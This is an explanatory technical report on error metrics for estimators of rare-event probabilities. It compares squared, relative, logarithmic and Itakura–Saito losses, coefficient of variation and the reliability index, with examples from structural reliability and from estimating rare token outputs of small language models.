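# Error metrics for estimators of rare probabilities across many targets

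## What is being scored: many small probabilities and one estimate for each

Rare-event estimation means estimating the probabilities of events too infrequent to observe by ordinary sampling, such as the collapse of a well-built bridge or one particular output from a language model. An estimator is a procedure that uses limited computation to produce one estimate of an event's probability. Researchers test an estimator by running it on many events whose probabilities they already know, either exactly or from a far larger computation than the estimator uses. An error metric turns the pairs of estimates and true values into a score.

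The choice of metric matters more than usual here because the true values in one test may range from one in a hundred thousand down to one in a billion, and an estimator can easily miss by a factor of a thousand or return zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the same estimates under several metrics and found that the ranking of their two leading estimators depended on the metric.

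### Two examples

The older example comes from structural engineering. An engineer has a computer model of a structure whose inputs (loads, material strengths, dimensions) vary at random according to known distributions. A limit-state function g reduces the model's output to one number. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) sets out the convention that the structure is safe when g is positive and fails when g ≤ 0. The probability of failure is then the probability that the random inputs give g ≤ 0. The model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. One run of the model can take hours or days.

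The second example is a language model. A transformer, the usual design for such models, takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always take the token with the highest logit as the output, so this model is deterministic too. They draw input texts at random and ask how often the output is one chosen token. This event also has the structural form, where g is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the chosen token's logit. The model outputs the chosen token when g falls below zero.

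In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the randomness in the output instead. They fix one prompt, sample the model's response at random, and estimate how often the response has some property. The probabilities mean something different, but the scoring problem is the same.

A target is one event whose probability we want to estimate, such as a particular structure failing or a particular token appearing on a given distribution of inputs. Its true probability is p, the estimate is p̂, and their ratio is r = p̂/p. A perfect estimate has r = 1, a tenfold overestimate has r = 10, a tenfold underestimate has r = 0.1, and an estimate of exactly zero has r = 0. Outside textbook cases, nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators use a reference probability from a very large sample instead.

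The literature has no common notation. Wu and Hilton write p for the true probability and q for the estimate, while Parulekar and Liu do the reverse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) presented Wu and Hilton's work in a blog post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which prints the paper's loss formula in the same letters but with their meanings swapped. A loss coded from the post will therefore penalize overestimates more heavily than underestimates, the opposite of the paper's loss.

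### Crude Monte Carlo and its zeros

Crude Monte Carlo, the simplest estimator, runs the model on N random inputs, counts the K runs in which the event occurs, and reports p̂ = K/N. This estimate has expected value p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Sudret calculates from the variance that bringing the standard deviation down to a tenth of p takes about 100/p runs, or a billion runs for p = 10⁻⁷.

With far fewer samples, the method fails when p is far below 1/N, because the estimate can only be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, and none of these is close to p. For example, if N = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and p = 10⁻⁷, the probability that the event never occurs is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^65,536, or about 99.3%, and the estimate is then zero. In nearly all the remaining cases, the event occurs once and the estimate is 1/65,536, about 150 times too high.

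| True probability p | Expected occurrences in 2¹⁶ samples | Chance of a zero estimate | r after a single occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 93.7% | 15 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0066 | 99.3% | 153 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00066 | 99.93% | 1,526 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000066 | 99.993% | 15,259 |

The average is still right in every row. At 10⁻⁷, a ratio of 153 with probability 0.65% and a ratio of 0 otherwise average out to 1. So an estimator can be unbiased but never come within a factor of 100 of the true probability. Wu and Hilton also point out that a sample mean that is almost always 0 can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

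Engineers face the same limit on sampling. In *Active learning for structural reliability*, Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) assembled 20 problems with reference failure probabilities from about 3 × 10⁻² down to about 10⁻⁷. For one problem, with a failure probability of 7.83 × 10⁻⁷, they estimated that crude Monte Carlo would need 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ samples for sufficient accuracy, but their own setting capped the sample size at 10⁷.

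### The Wu and Hilton testbed

Most of the published comparisons of metrics for language models use one set of targets, which Wu and Hilton built. It has three small transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and eight input distributions:

- hex: strings of hexadecimal characters
- camel: capitalized word fragments as they occur in Python code
- colon: Python tokens ending with a colon
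- if: Python tokens beginning with "if"
- caps: capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed"
- english: English words
- spanish: Spanish words
- icl: a fixed pattern of letters and matching words, with the gaps filled at random

Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and the token at each position is independent of the others. This independence makes some of the estimators possible, but it also makes most inputs gibberish.

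For each of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and used each token's output frequency as its reference probability. They then picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hex distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of them. The 24 pairs have 5,926 targets in total. Reference probabilities near 10⁻⁹ are noisy because they are based on only about four occurrences.

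Each estimator gets roughly 2¹⁶ model calls per target. Wu and Hilton chose this figure so that crude Monte Carlo would almost never return a positive estimate. That holds over most of the range, but at the top, where p = 10⁻⁵, nearly half of all crude Monte Carlo runs sample the event at least once. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, with qualitatively the same results on both halves.

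### The estimators

Importance sampling replaces the original input distribution with one under which the target is common. To correct for this change, it weights each occurrence by how much less likely that input was originally. Wu and Hilton introduced two versions.

ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) uses the model's gradients to work out how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, and samples the helpful tokens more often. It still samples the token at each position independently, so it can miss targets that depend on particular combinations of tokens.

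MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) takes a random walk through whole input texts, changing one token at a time and favoring texts that give the target a high logit. This lets it exploit combinations of tokens. It draws 1.5 × 2¹⁶ samples and discards the first third as a warm-up.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), also from Wu and Hilton, records the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes the logits) on n random inputs. It splits each input's activations into a part along one direction chosen for the target and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and reports the fraction of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

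GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), from Parulekar and Liu, starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the roughly 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, moves them randomly under a fitted distribution, and repeats the process until the activations it keeps produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so about 18 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷.

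ITGIS and MHIS return zero whenever their search finds no input that triggers the target, and Parulekar and Liu report that this happens often for the rarest targets. QLD seldom has this problem because its 2¹⁶ records give 2³² combinations, which equals the number of inputs used to compute the reference probabilities.

The methods compared have unequal running times. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and roughly 3 to 7 times as long as the two importance sampling methods. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results, so their QLD scores differ from those in Wu and Hilton's paper.

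### Why plain squared error fails

The standard loss for a numerical estimate is squared error, (p̂ − p)². For a tenfold overestimate it equals (10p − p)² = 81p², which is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ when p = 10⁻⁵ and 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ when p = 10⁻⁹. The same relative error therefore counts 10⁸ times as much for the more probable target, so an average of squared errors over many targets mostly measures accuracy on the few most probable ones.

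Squared error also favors an estimator that returns zero for every target. Its loss on each target is p². Crude Monte Carlo is unbiased, so its expected loss equals its variance, about p/N, which is 1/(Np) times as large. With N = 2¹⁶ samples and p = 10⁻⁷, the expected loss from sampling is about 150 times the loss from always returning zero. A tenfold overestimate has 81 times the loss of zero, even though it gives the probability to within an order of magnitude.

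Wu and Hilton rejected squared error because it is insensitive to large relative errors in tiny probabilities. In their example, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, which is wrong by ninety orders of magnitude, yet the squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰. A loss that depends on p̂ and p only through their ratio avoids this problem. Parulekar and Liu plotted the loss for a fixed tenfold error, in each direction, for probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Squared error changed by orders of magnitude across that range, while log squared error and Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton adopted, stayed constant.

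### Run noise, bias and differences between targets

Suppose an estimator returns r = 0.01 on some target. The low value may be due to chance in that run, the estimator may underestimate on every target, or it may do well on most targets but fail on this one every time. A single value of r cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can an average loss over targets when each target has had only one run, as in the main comparisons of Parulekar and Liu.

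Repeated runs make it possible to separate them. Write r_ij for the ratio on target i in run j. As long as no estimate is zero,

log₁₀ r_ij = b + t_i + u_ij,

where b is the average error over all targets and runs, t_i is how far target i's own average departs from b, and u_ij is what remains for the single run. The logarithm to base 10 counts orders of magnitude, so a value of −2 means a hundredfold underestimate. The term b measures systematic bias across the testbed, the spread of the t_i measures differences between targets, and the spread of the u_ij measures variation between runs. This b is not the bias of elementary statistics, which compares the mean of p̂ with p on one target. Crude Monte Carlo has no bias in that elementary sense, and it has no b at all on a small budget, because the logarithm of zero does not exist.

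Parulekar and Liu measured these spreads for GA-AMLS and QLD with five runs on each of 264 targets. The typical standard deviation of log₁₀ p̂ between runs was at most 0.10 for GA-AMLS and 0.04 for QLD, or factors of about 1.26 and 1.10. Between targets it was 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, so the typical departure ranged from a factor of four to more than a thousand. Variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance in any setting, so a second run of either method mostly repeats the first run's error. They chose 24 of the targets because GA-AMLS badly underestimated them. This widens the spread between targets for GA-AMLS in three of the ten settings, but the effect is far too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of variation.

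More computation does not necessarily remove such errors either. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its normal budget, it improved at first but leveled off while still performing worse than the importance sampling methods. They attribute this to QLD's assumption that the two parts of an activation are independent, which more samples cannot correct. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD's estimates are too high overall, and the excess grows as targets get rarer, so some of what the formula assigns to t_i is also systematic.

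The problem with GA-AMLS is the distribution it fits to the activations. On 12 hex targets, 8% of its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 when it used its usual heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% when it used a Gaussian.

An estimator can also have little bias but high variance. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, prove that their estimator is unbiased in the elementary sense, then run it repeatedly on a single target with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The version with the largest gain over crude Monte Carlo averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, 4% too high, but the standard deviation of a single run was 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the reference probability. Another version, also unbiased in theory, returned zero in 91% of its runs.

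## Repeating the estimate on one problem: coefficient of variation and relative error

Structural engineers usually judge an estimator by running it many times on one problem and measuring how much the results scatter. The standard summary is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. A CoV of 10% describes the same relative scatter at p = 10⁻³ as at p = 10⁻⁹.

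For crude Monte Carlo, the CoV follows from the variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by the mean, p, gives

CoV = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For a rare event this is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of occurrences. A CoV of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected occurrences, and a CoV of 1% requires 10,000. Sudret's figure of 100/p runs comes from the 10% case. With the 2¹⁶ samples that Wu and Hilton allow, the CoV for an event with p = 10⁻⁷ is about 1,200%.

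In this report, relative error means |r − 1|, the distance between one estimate and the truth as a fraction of the truth. Unlike a CoV, it requires a reference probability to compute. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "relative error" for the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is a CoV.

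### Scatter between runs and scatter inside one run

An evaluator can measure the CoV directly by running the estimator many times with fresh random numbers, or estimate it from a single run. For crude Monte Carlo, the single-run estimate uses the formula above with p̂ in place of p. Moustapha and colleagues use this estimate as a stopping rule, adding samples in batches of 100,000 until it falls below 2.5% or the total reaches 10⁷. A CoV of 2.5% requires about 1,600 failures, so only problems with p above roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ can be expected to meet the target before the cap. At p = 7.83 × 10⁻⁷, the full 10⁷ samples contain about eight failures, and the CoV is 36%.

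In importance sampling, each sample contributes its weight if the event occurs and zero if it does not. The standard deviation of these N contributions, divided by √N and by their mean, estimates the CoV of the run. This needs no extra samples because it reuses those behind the probability estimate, but if they missed part of the event, the estimated CoV will not account for that part.

The CoV across runs can differ widely from the CoV estimated within a run. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) ran several importance samplers 20 times each, with 100,000 samples per run. For one sampler, on a 100-dimensional problem with p = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, the reported CoV is 0.636. Its 20 estimates range from 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ and average 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the largest estimate accounts for almost their entire sum. This makes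 the CoV across runs about 4.4. The reported value is probably an average of the CoVs estimated within each run.

### Combining scatter with bias

The CoV measures the spread of the estimates relative to their own mean, not the true probability, so dividing every estimate by 1,000 would not change it. A full description of the error also requires the relative bias, b = E[r] − 1, where E is the average over all possible runs. (In the previous section, b stood for an average logarithmic error.) An estimator that is 20% too low on average has b = −0.2.

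The ratio r has mean 1 + b, so its standard deviation is (1 + b) × CoV. The mean of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Applying this to r − 1 gives

E[(r − 1)²] = b² + (1 + b)² × CoV².

The left side is the mean squared relative error. Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) relative error, is easier to read because it is on the same scale as the CoV.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, report both quantities for every problem, from 50 runs each. They call one of them the "relative MSE error", but their formula is |b|, the absolute difference between the mean estimate and the reference, divided by the reference. It does not include the scatter between runs.

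One of their problems has three separate failure regions, and the third is easy to miss when the failure threshold z is high. They compare their method, Safe-ICE, with an older method, ICE. Both gradually shift a mixture of distributions toward the failure region, but Safe-ICE adds a heavy-tailed component that searches more widely. The table gives their results for Safe-ICE and ICE with three mixture components. The RMS columns are calculated from the formula above and assume that the bias is downward, because missing a region lowers the estimate.

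| z | ICE: size of bias | ICE: CoV | ICE: RMS relative error | Safe-ICE: size of bias | Safe-ICE: CoV | Safe-ICE: RMS relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.024 | 0.607 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.05 |
| 3.5 | 0.151 | 0.324 | 0.31 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.06 |
| 4.0 | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.27 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.11 |
| 4.5 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.25 | 0.084 | 0.152 | 0.16 |

As z rises, the CoV of ICE falls from 61% to 7% while its bias grows tenfold. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the bias to samples that miss the third region. Runs that all miss the same region tend to give similar estimates, and therefore a low CoV. At z = 4.5, ICE has half the CoV of Safe-ICE but a larger total error, so ranking by CoV alone would favor the worse method.

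The bias b is estimated from M runs, with a standard error of about (1 + b) × CoV/√M. For ICE at z = 3.0 the standard error is 0.08, so the measured bias of 0.024 could easily be chance. At z = 4.5 it is 0.008, so the measured bias of 0.242 is too large to be chance.

Lorek and colleagues report a more extreme case. One of their samplers has a CoV of 0.115 on a problem with p = 4.2 × 10⁻³, but its estimate is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 1,000 times too low. By their count, 19 of its 20 runs failed, giving a zero or non-finite estimate.

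### A missed region and a lucky jackpot

The CoV can be small even when the error is large. Suppose an event can happen in two separate regions of the input space, each with probability p/2. An importance sampler centered on the first region draws 10,000 samples, and none of them lands in the second. It estimates the first region's probability with a CoV of 2%, so its estimate is close to 0.5p, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48p to 0.52p. The relative bias is b = −0.5, and the mean squared relative error is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.2501. The RMS relative error is therefore 50%, and almost all of it is bias.

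Repeating the run may not reveal the problem. Suppose each sample has a one in 10⁸ chance of landing in the second region. Importance sampling compensates by giving such samples an average weight of (p/2)/10⁻⁸. One of them among 10,000 samples adds about 5,000p to the estimate, and this happens in about one run in 10,000. The mean over all runs is 0.5p + 10⁻⁴ × 5,000p = p, so the sampler is unbiased, but its true CoV is about 50. An evaluator who runs it 20 or 50 times will almost certainly see a CoV of 2% and estimates of about half the true value.

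Moustapha and colleagues encountered this difficulty in their benchmark. Their standard importance sampler draws from a Gaussian centered on the single most probable failure point. One of the benchmark problems has four disjoint failure regions, and they report that this sampler cannot solve it.

The opposite failure is an estimator with no bias and a very large CoV. Suppose it returns 100p in 1% of runs and zero in the rest, so that no single run is close to p. The mean is still p, so b = 0. The mean of r² is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the variance of r is 99 and the CoV is √99, or about 9.95.

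Crude Monte Carlo on a small budget behaves in much the same way, but a few repeats may not show it. If each run has a 99% chance of returning zero, all 20 runs return zero with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the CoV is then undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Like plain squared error, mean squared relative error is lower for a constant estimate of zero (1) than for this estimator (99), because the relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 1.

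### The reliability index

The benchmark of Moustapha and colleagues covers 39 strategies and 20 problems, with 15 repeats of nearly every combination. Each strategy fits a surrogate, a fast approximation of the structural model, to a small number of runs of that model. It then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate. The benchmark reports the relative error of the reliability index, not of the failure probability.

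The reliability index for a failure probability p is β = −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A normal variable has probability p of landing more than β standard deviations above its mean. A failure probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to β = 3.09, and 10⁻⁶ to β = 4.75. Moustapha and colleagues score each run by |β̂ − β|/β, where β̂ is the index computed from the estimate p̂.

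The same multiplicative error in p changes β by different amounts at different levels of rarity:

| True p | β | Change in β if p̂ is ten times too high | Change in β if p̂ is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | −25% | +20% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | −13% | +11% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | −10% | +9% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20 | −9% | +8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | −6% | +6% |

For small p, β grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/p)). A tenfold error in p always shifts ln p by 2.3, which is a smaller fraction of ln p for rarer events, and taking the square root reduces the relative change further.

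When Moustapha and colleagues rank the benchmark's strategies by the number of model runs needed, they treat a run as acceptable if its error in β is at most 5%. This allows p̂ to be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 for their most probable failure (p = 3.14 × 10⁻²) and about four for their rarest (p = 1.31 × 10⁻⁷). Even so, they found larger errors in β on average for the rarest problems, so the decline in accuracy must be steeper when measured in p. An estimate of zero for p gives an infinite β̂ and therefore an infinite error in β, but its relative error in p is only 1.

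No strategy was best on every problem, and the ranking depended on the criterion. The strategy that ranked best on number of model runs used a stopping rule that halts when β stops changing from one step to the next. The one that ranked best on error in β also required the surrogate's own uncertainty about β to be small. The first rule stops sooner, but sometimes too soon. To combine the two criteria, Moustapha and colleagues multiply the error in β by the ratio of the number of model runs to the median number for that problem. They note that this product depends mostly on the error, because errors vary by orders of magnitude and run counts vary much less.

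### Runs in which crude Monte Carlo saw nothing

Besides the CoV, Lorek and colleagues report the absolute log error, |ln p̂ − ln p|, averaged over 20 runs. This error reflects bias as well as scatter because it compares each estimate with a reference value. If the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal with small scatter, it should be about 0.8 times the CoV. A much larger value suggests bias or an error in the reference. For example, on a problem built from an image classifier, one sampler has a CoV of 0.7% but a mean log error of 0.054. Six of the samplers give a probability near 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the reference is 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the reference may be wrong.

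They also report variance reduction, which is the variance of crude Monte Carlo divided by the variance of the method under test. This is a problem when crude Monte Carlo never samples the event, because its estimated variance is then zero. On their rarest main benchmark problem, with p = 4.79 × 10⁻⁶, this happened in 16 of the 20 runs. They exclude those 16 runs when computing variance reduction but keep all 20 for the mean estimate, log error and CoV of the other methods.

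Dropping the empty runs makes crude Monte Carlo look more variable than it is. Its mean estimate over all 20 runs was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which implies nine occurrences in total, all in the four remaining runs. In those four, its average estimate was 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the true probability, and its estimated variance was too high by the same factor. Lorek and colleagues report that one of the new samplers reduces variance by a factor of 186,000. Using the exact variance of crude Monte Carlo, p(1 − p)/N, with the sampler's reported CoV gives a factor of about 40,000, which is still a very large gain. An evaluator who knows p can always use the exact variance and doesn't need to drop any runs.

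The formula for the CoV of crude Monte Carlo can also be used to check published tables. For this problem it gives 1.44, but the printed value is 0.0039. The printed value equals the CoV of the last sampler listed, and the same match occurs for the other problems, so it appears to be a copying error. As a result, the paper's summary table lists crude Monte Carlo as the best baseline by CoV on three problems.

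### Efficiency as events become rarer

Theorists ask how an estimator's cost grows as p shrinks. They consider a family of events with a rarity parameter γ, such as the height of a flood, and let p tend to zero as γ increases. Let Z be the contribution of one sample to an unbiased estimate. For crude Monte Carlo, Z is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. For importance sampling, it is the weight or 0. Bai and colleagues set out two standard criteria:

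- **Bounded relative error:** Var(Z)/p² stays below some fixed number as p tends to zero. The number of samples needed for a given CoV then stays bounded, however rare the event.
- **Logarithmic efficiency**, also called asymptotic efficiency: log E[Z²]/log p tends to 2. The number of samples needed may grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p.

The limit of 2 is the best possible because E[Z²] is at least p². Crude Monte Carlo has E[Z²] = p, so its ratio is always 1 and it meets neither criterion.

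These criteria use the variance because of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation:

P(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ Var(Z)/(Nδ²p²).

If the right side is small, the estimate is probably within a fraction δ of the truth. A small variance is therefore sufficient for accuracy but not necessary, and Bai and colleagues argue that requiring it leads people to reject useful estimators.

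Their argument concerns importance samplers that cover only the most probable part of an event. The usual advice is to find the most likely point in every important region and sample around all of them. If the sampler omits a region, a sample may still land there and receive a huge weight, and the variance includes this possibility even if it would never happen in practice. With a moderate number of samples, almost certainly none will land there, and the estimate will be close to the probability of the covered regions, which may be nearly all of p.

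In one example from Bai and colleagues, the rare event is that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance γ falls above γ or below −2γ. The importance sampler shifts the mean to γ and makes no adjustment for the lower region. They prove that E[Z²]/p² grows exponentially in γ, so the sampler is not logarithmically efficient.

At γ = 16, the upper region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower one 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10,000 samples, the theoretical CoV is about 5,300, but the chance that any of them lands in the lower region is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. When none does, the estimate has a CoV of 2.1% and omits two parts in 10¹¹ of the true probability. A rule based on variance would therefore reject an estimator that is accurate to within a few percent in essentially every run.

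In one experiment, Bai and colleagues estimated the probability that a ten-step random walk exceeds a fixed height, a problem with ten important points. Sampling around only the most likely point gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of ±0.52 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling around all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with an interval of ±1.12 × 10⁻⁸, about twice as wide, because the method spread the same 10,000 samples over more points.

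In another, they estimated how often random noise makes a small neural network misclassify a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 important points took a week, and there may be many more. Estimates using from 1 to 41 points were nearly the same, and they agreed with crude Monte Carlo at the noise levels where it produced an estimate. Crude Monte Carlo couldn't check the estimates for the rarest misclassifications, which could agree with one another even if they all omitted the same regions.

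Bai and colleagues propose probabilistic efficiency in place of variance. For a small tolerance ε, they take the smallest δ that the relative error exceeds with probability at most ε. An estimator is strongly efficient if this δ tends to zero while the number of samples grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, and weakly efficient if δ instead stays below 1 in the limit.

The strong version matches the ordinary meaning of an accurate estimate, but the weak version permits very large underestimates. If a sampler covers a fraction c of the probability and estimates that part well, its δ tends to at most 1 − c. The sampler that finds one of two equal regions is therefore weakly efficient even though its estimate is 50% too low, and so is one that finds only 1% of the probability and is wrong by two orders of magnitude. The weak version thus doesn't guarantee the right order of magnitude, although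 Bai and colleagues defend it on the grounds that getting the magnitude right can be enough for a very small probability. An estimator that always returns zero has δ = 1 and narrowly fails the weak version.

Their argument works when the omitted regions hold a negligible share of p, as in the normal example, where the share can be calculated. In practice, nobody knows how much of p lies in regions the sampler has not found. In the three-region problem of Gao and Karniadakis, the estimate missed about a quarter of the probability. Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance-based ones, which they call safer when it is feasible to find all the important points.

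## Scoring the ratio of estimate to truth: logarithmic and Itakura–Saito losses

The coefficient of variation describes many runs on one target. When there are many targets with one run on each, an evaluator instead averages a loss over the targets. This loss usually depends only on the ratio r = p̂/p.

### Four losses and their values

Four losses of this kind appear in the literature on rare events:

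- Relative error: |r − 1|
- Absolute log error: |ln r|
- Log squared error: (ln r)²
- Itakura–Saito loss: 1/r + ln r − 1

Each loss is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else. For Itakura–Saito loss, this follows from the inequality x − 1 ≥ ln x, with x = 1/r.

| Estimate | r | Relative error | Absolute log error | Log squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 100 | 99 | 4.61 | 21.2 | 3.62 |
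| 10 times too high | 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 1.40 |
| Twice too high | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Half the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 10 times too low | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 6.70 |
| 100 times too low | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 21.2 | 94.4 |

Each of the two logarithmic losses gives the same penalty to an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. Relative error penalizes overestimates more, since it never exceeds 1 for an underestimate but grows linearly with r for an overestimate. Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more. It is roughly 1/r for a large underestimate and only about ln r − 1 for a large overestimate.

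For small errors, Itakura–Saito loss is nearly symmetric. With s = ln r, it equals

e^(−s) + s − 1 = s²/2 − s³/6 + …,

and the first term is half the log squared error. At r = 1.1, Itakura–Saito loss is 0.0044 and half the log squared error is 0.0045. At r = 10, they are 1.40 and 2.65. The choice between the two therefore hardly matters for estimators that are accurate to 10%, but the language model estimators often miss by a factor of ten or more.

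Papers may use different bases for the logarithm, which can cause mistakes when comparing their errors. Switching from the natural logarithm to base 10 divides the absolute log error by 2.3 and the log squared error by 5.3. Wu and Hilton write only "log", but their results imply the natural logarithm. They report log squared errors of up to 9.1 for the best constant estimate, and in base 10 this error cannot exceed 4 when the probabilities span four orders of magnitude.

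The term "relative error" also has more than one meaning. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls |r − 1| the absolute percentage error and uses "relative error" for the difference divided by the forecast, which is |1 − 1/r|. It is 0.9 for a tenfold overestimate and 9 for a tenfold underestimate, the reverse of the values in the table.

### The best estimate when p is uncertain

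An estimator has limited computation, so it usually can't narrow p to a single value. Suppose it has narrowed p to two equally likely values, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The best estimate to report depends on the loss. The table gives the average loss over these two values for three candidate estimates.

| Loss | Best report | Loss for 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Loss for 10⁻⁷ | Loss for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito loss | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 49 | 4,995 |
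| Log squared error | 10⁻⁷ | 36.5 | 21.2 | 42.4 |
| Absolute log error | anything from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Relative error | 10⁻⁹ | 2,500 | 50 | 0.5 |

In forecasting theory, a loss elicits a summary of a probability distribution if reporting that summary minimizes the expected loss. Itakura–Saito loss elicits the mean, here about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Squared error also elicits the mean, so log squared error, which is squared error applied to ln p, elicits the mean of ln p and therefore the geometric mean of p. Absolute log error elicits the median, and with two equally likely values, every number between them is a median.

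Gneiting shows that expected relative error is lowest when the estimator reports the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each possible value of p has its probability multiplied by 1/p. In the equal-odds example, this gives 10⁻⁹ ten thousand times as much weight as 10⁻⁵. Even if 10⁻⁵ had probability 99.9% and 10⁻⁹ only 0.1%, the best report would still be 10⁻⁹. For squared relative error, the best report is the mean of 1/p divided by the mean of 1/p², which in the equal-odds example is again about 10⁻⁹.

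Gneiting demonstrates the effect with a simulation of a volatile asset over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows the random process and forecasts the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05, although the long-run average value is 1. When the error is |r − 1|, with the day's actual value in place of p, the statistician's mean error was 258,000 and the pessimist's was 14,000. A forecaster who always gave 10⁻¹⁰ had a mean error of 1.00. The first two errors are so large because some of the actual values are very close to zero. The forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ has the lowest mean error because the error of an underestimate can never exceed 1.

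The remaining choice is between the mean and the geometric mean. Multiplying the mean by the number of trials gives the expected number of events. In the two-value example, this is 5,000 events for a billion trials, whereas using the geometric mean would give 100. Someone who needs to know how many events to expect should therefore use a loss that elicits the mean.

However, the mean barely depends on the lower possibility. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻²⁰ leaves the mean at 5 × 10⁻⁶ but lowers the geometric mean to 3 × 10⁻¹³. In the original example, the mean is within a factor of two of the truth if p = 10⁻⁵ but 5,000 times too high if p = 10⁻⁹, while the geometric mean is off by a factor of 100 either way. This is a reason to use log squared error if the main goal is to limit the largest error in orders of magnitude.

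### Why Itakura–Saito loss elicits the mean

The proof starts from a single trial. Let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and give the estimate p̂ the loss

y/p̂ + ln p̂.

Since y has expected value p, the expected loss is p/p̂ + ln p̂. Its derivative with respect to p̂ is (p̂ − p)/p̂², which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected loss has a single minimum at p̂ = p. The minimum value is 1 + ln p. Subtracting it leaves

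p/p̂ + ln p̂ − 1 − ln p = 1/r + ln r − 1.

Itakura–Saito loss is therefore the expected extra cost of reporting p̂ when the true probability is p.

If p itself is uncertain and has mean m, then y also has mean m, and the same calculation puts the minimum at p̂ = m. The expected loss contains p only in the term p/p̂, so averaging over p just replaces p with m. Log squared error contains (ln p)² and a term proportional to ln p · ln p̂, so the p̂ that minimizes its average depends on the mean of ln p instead.

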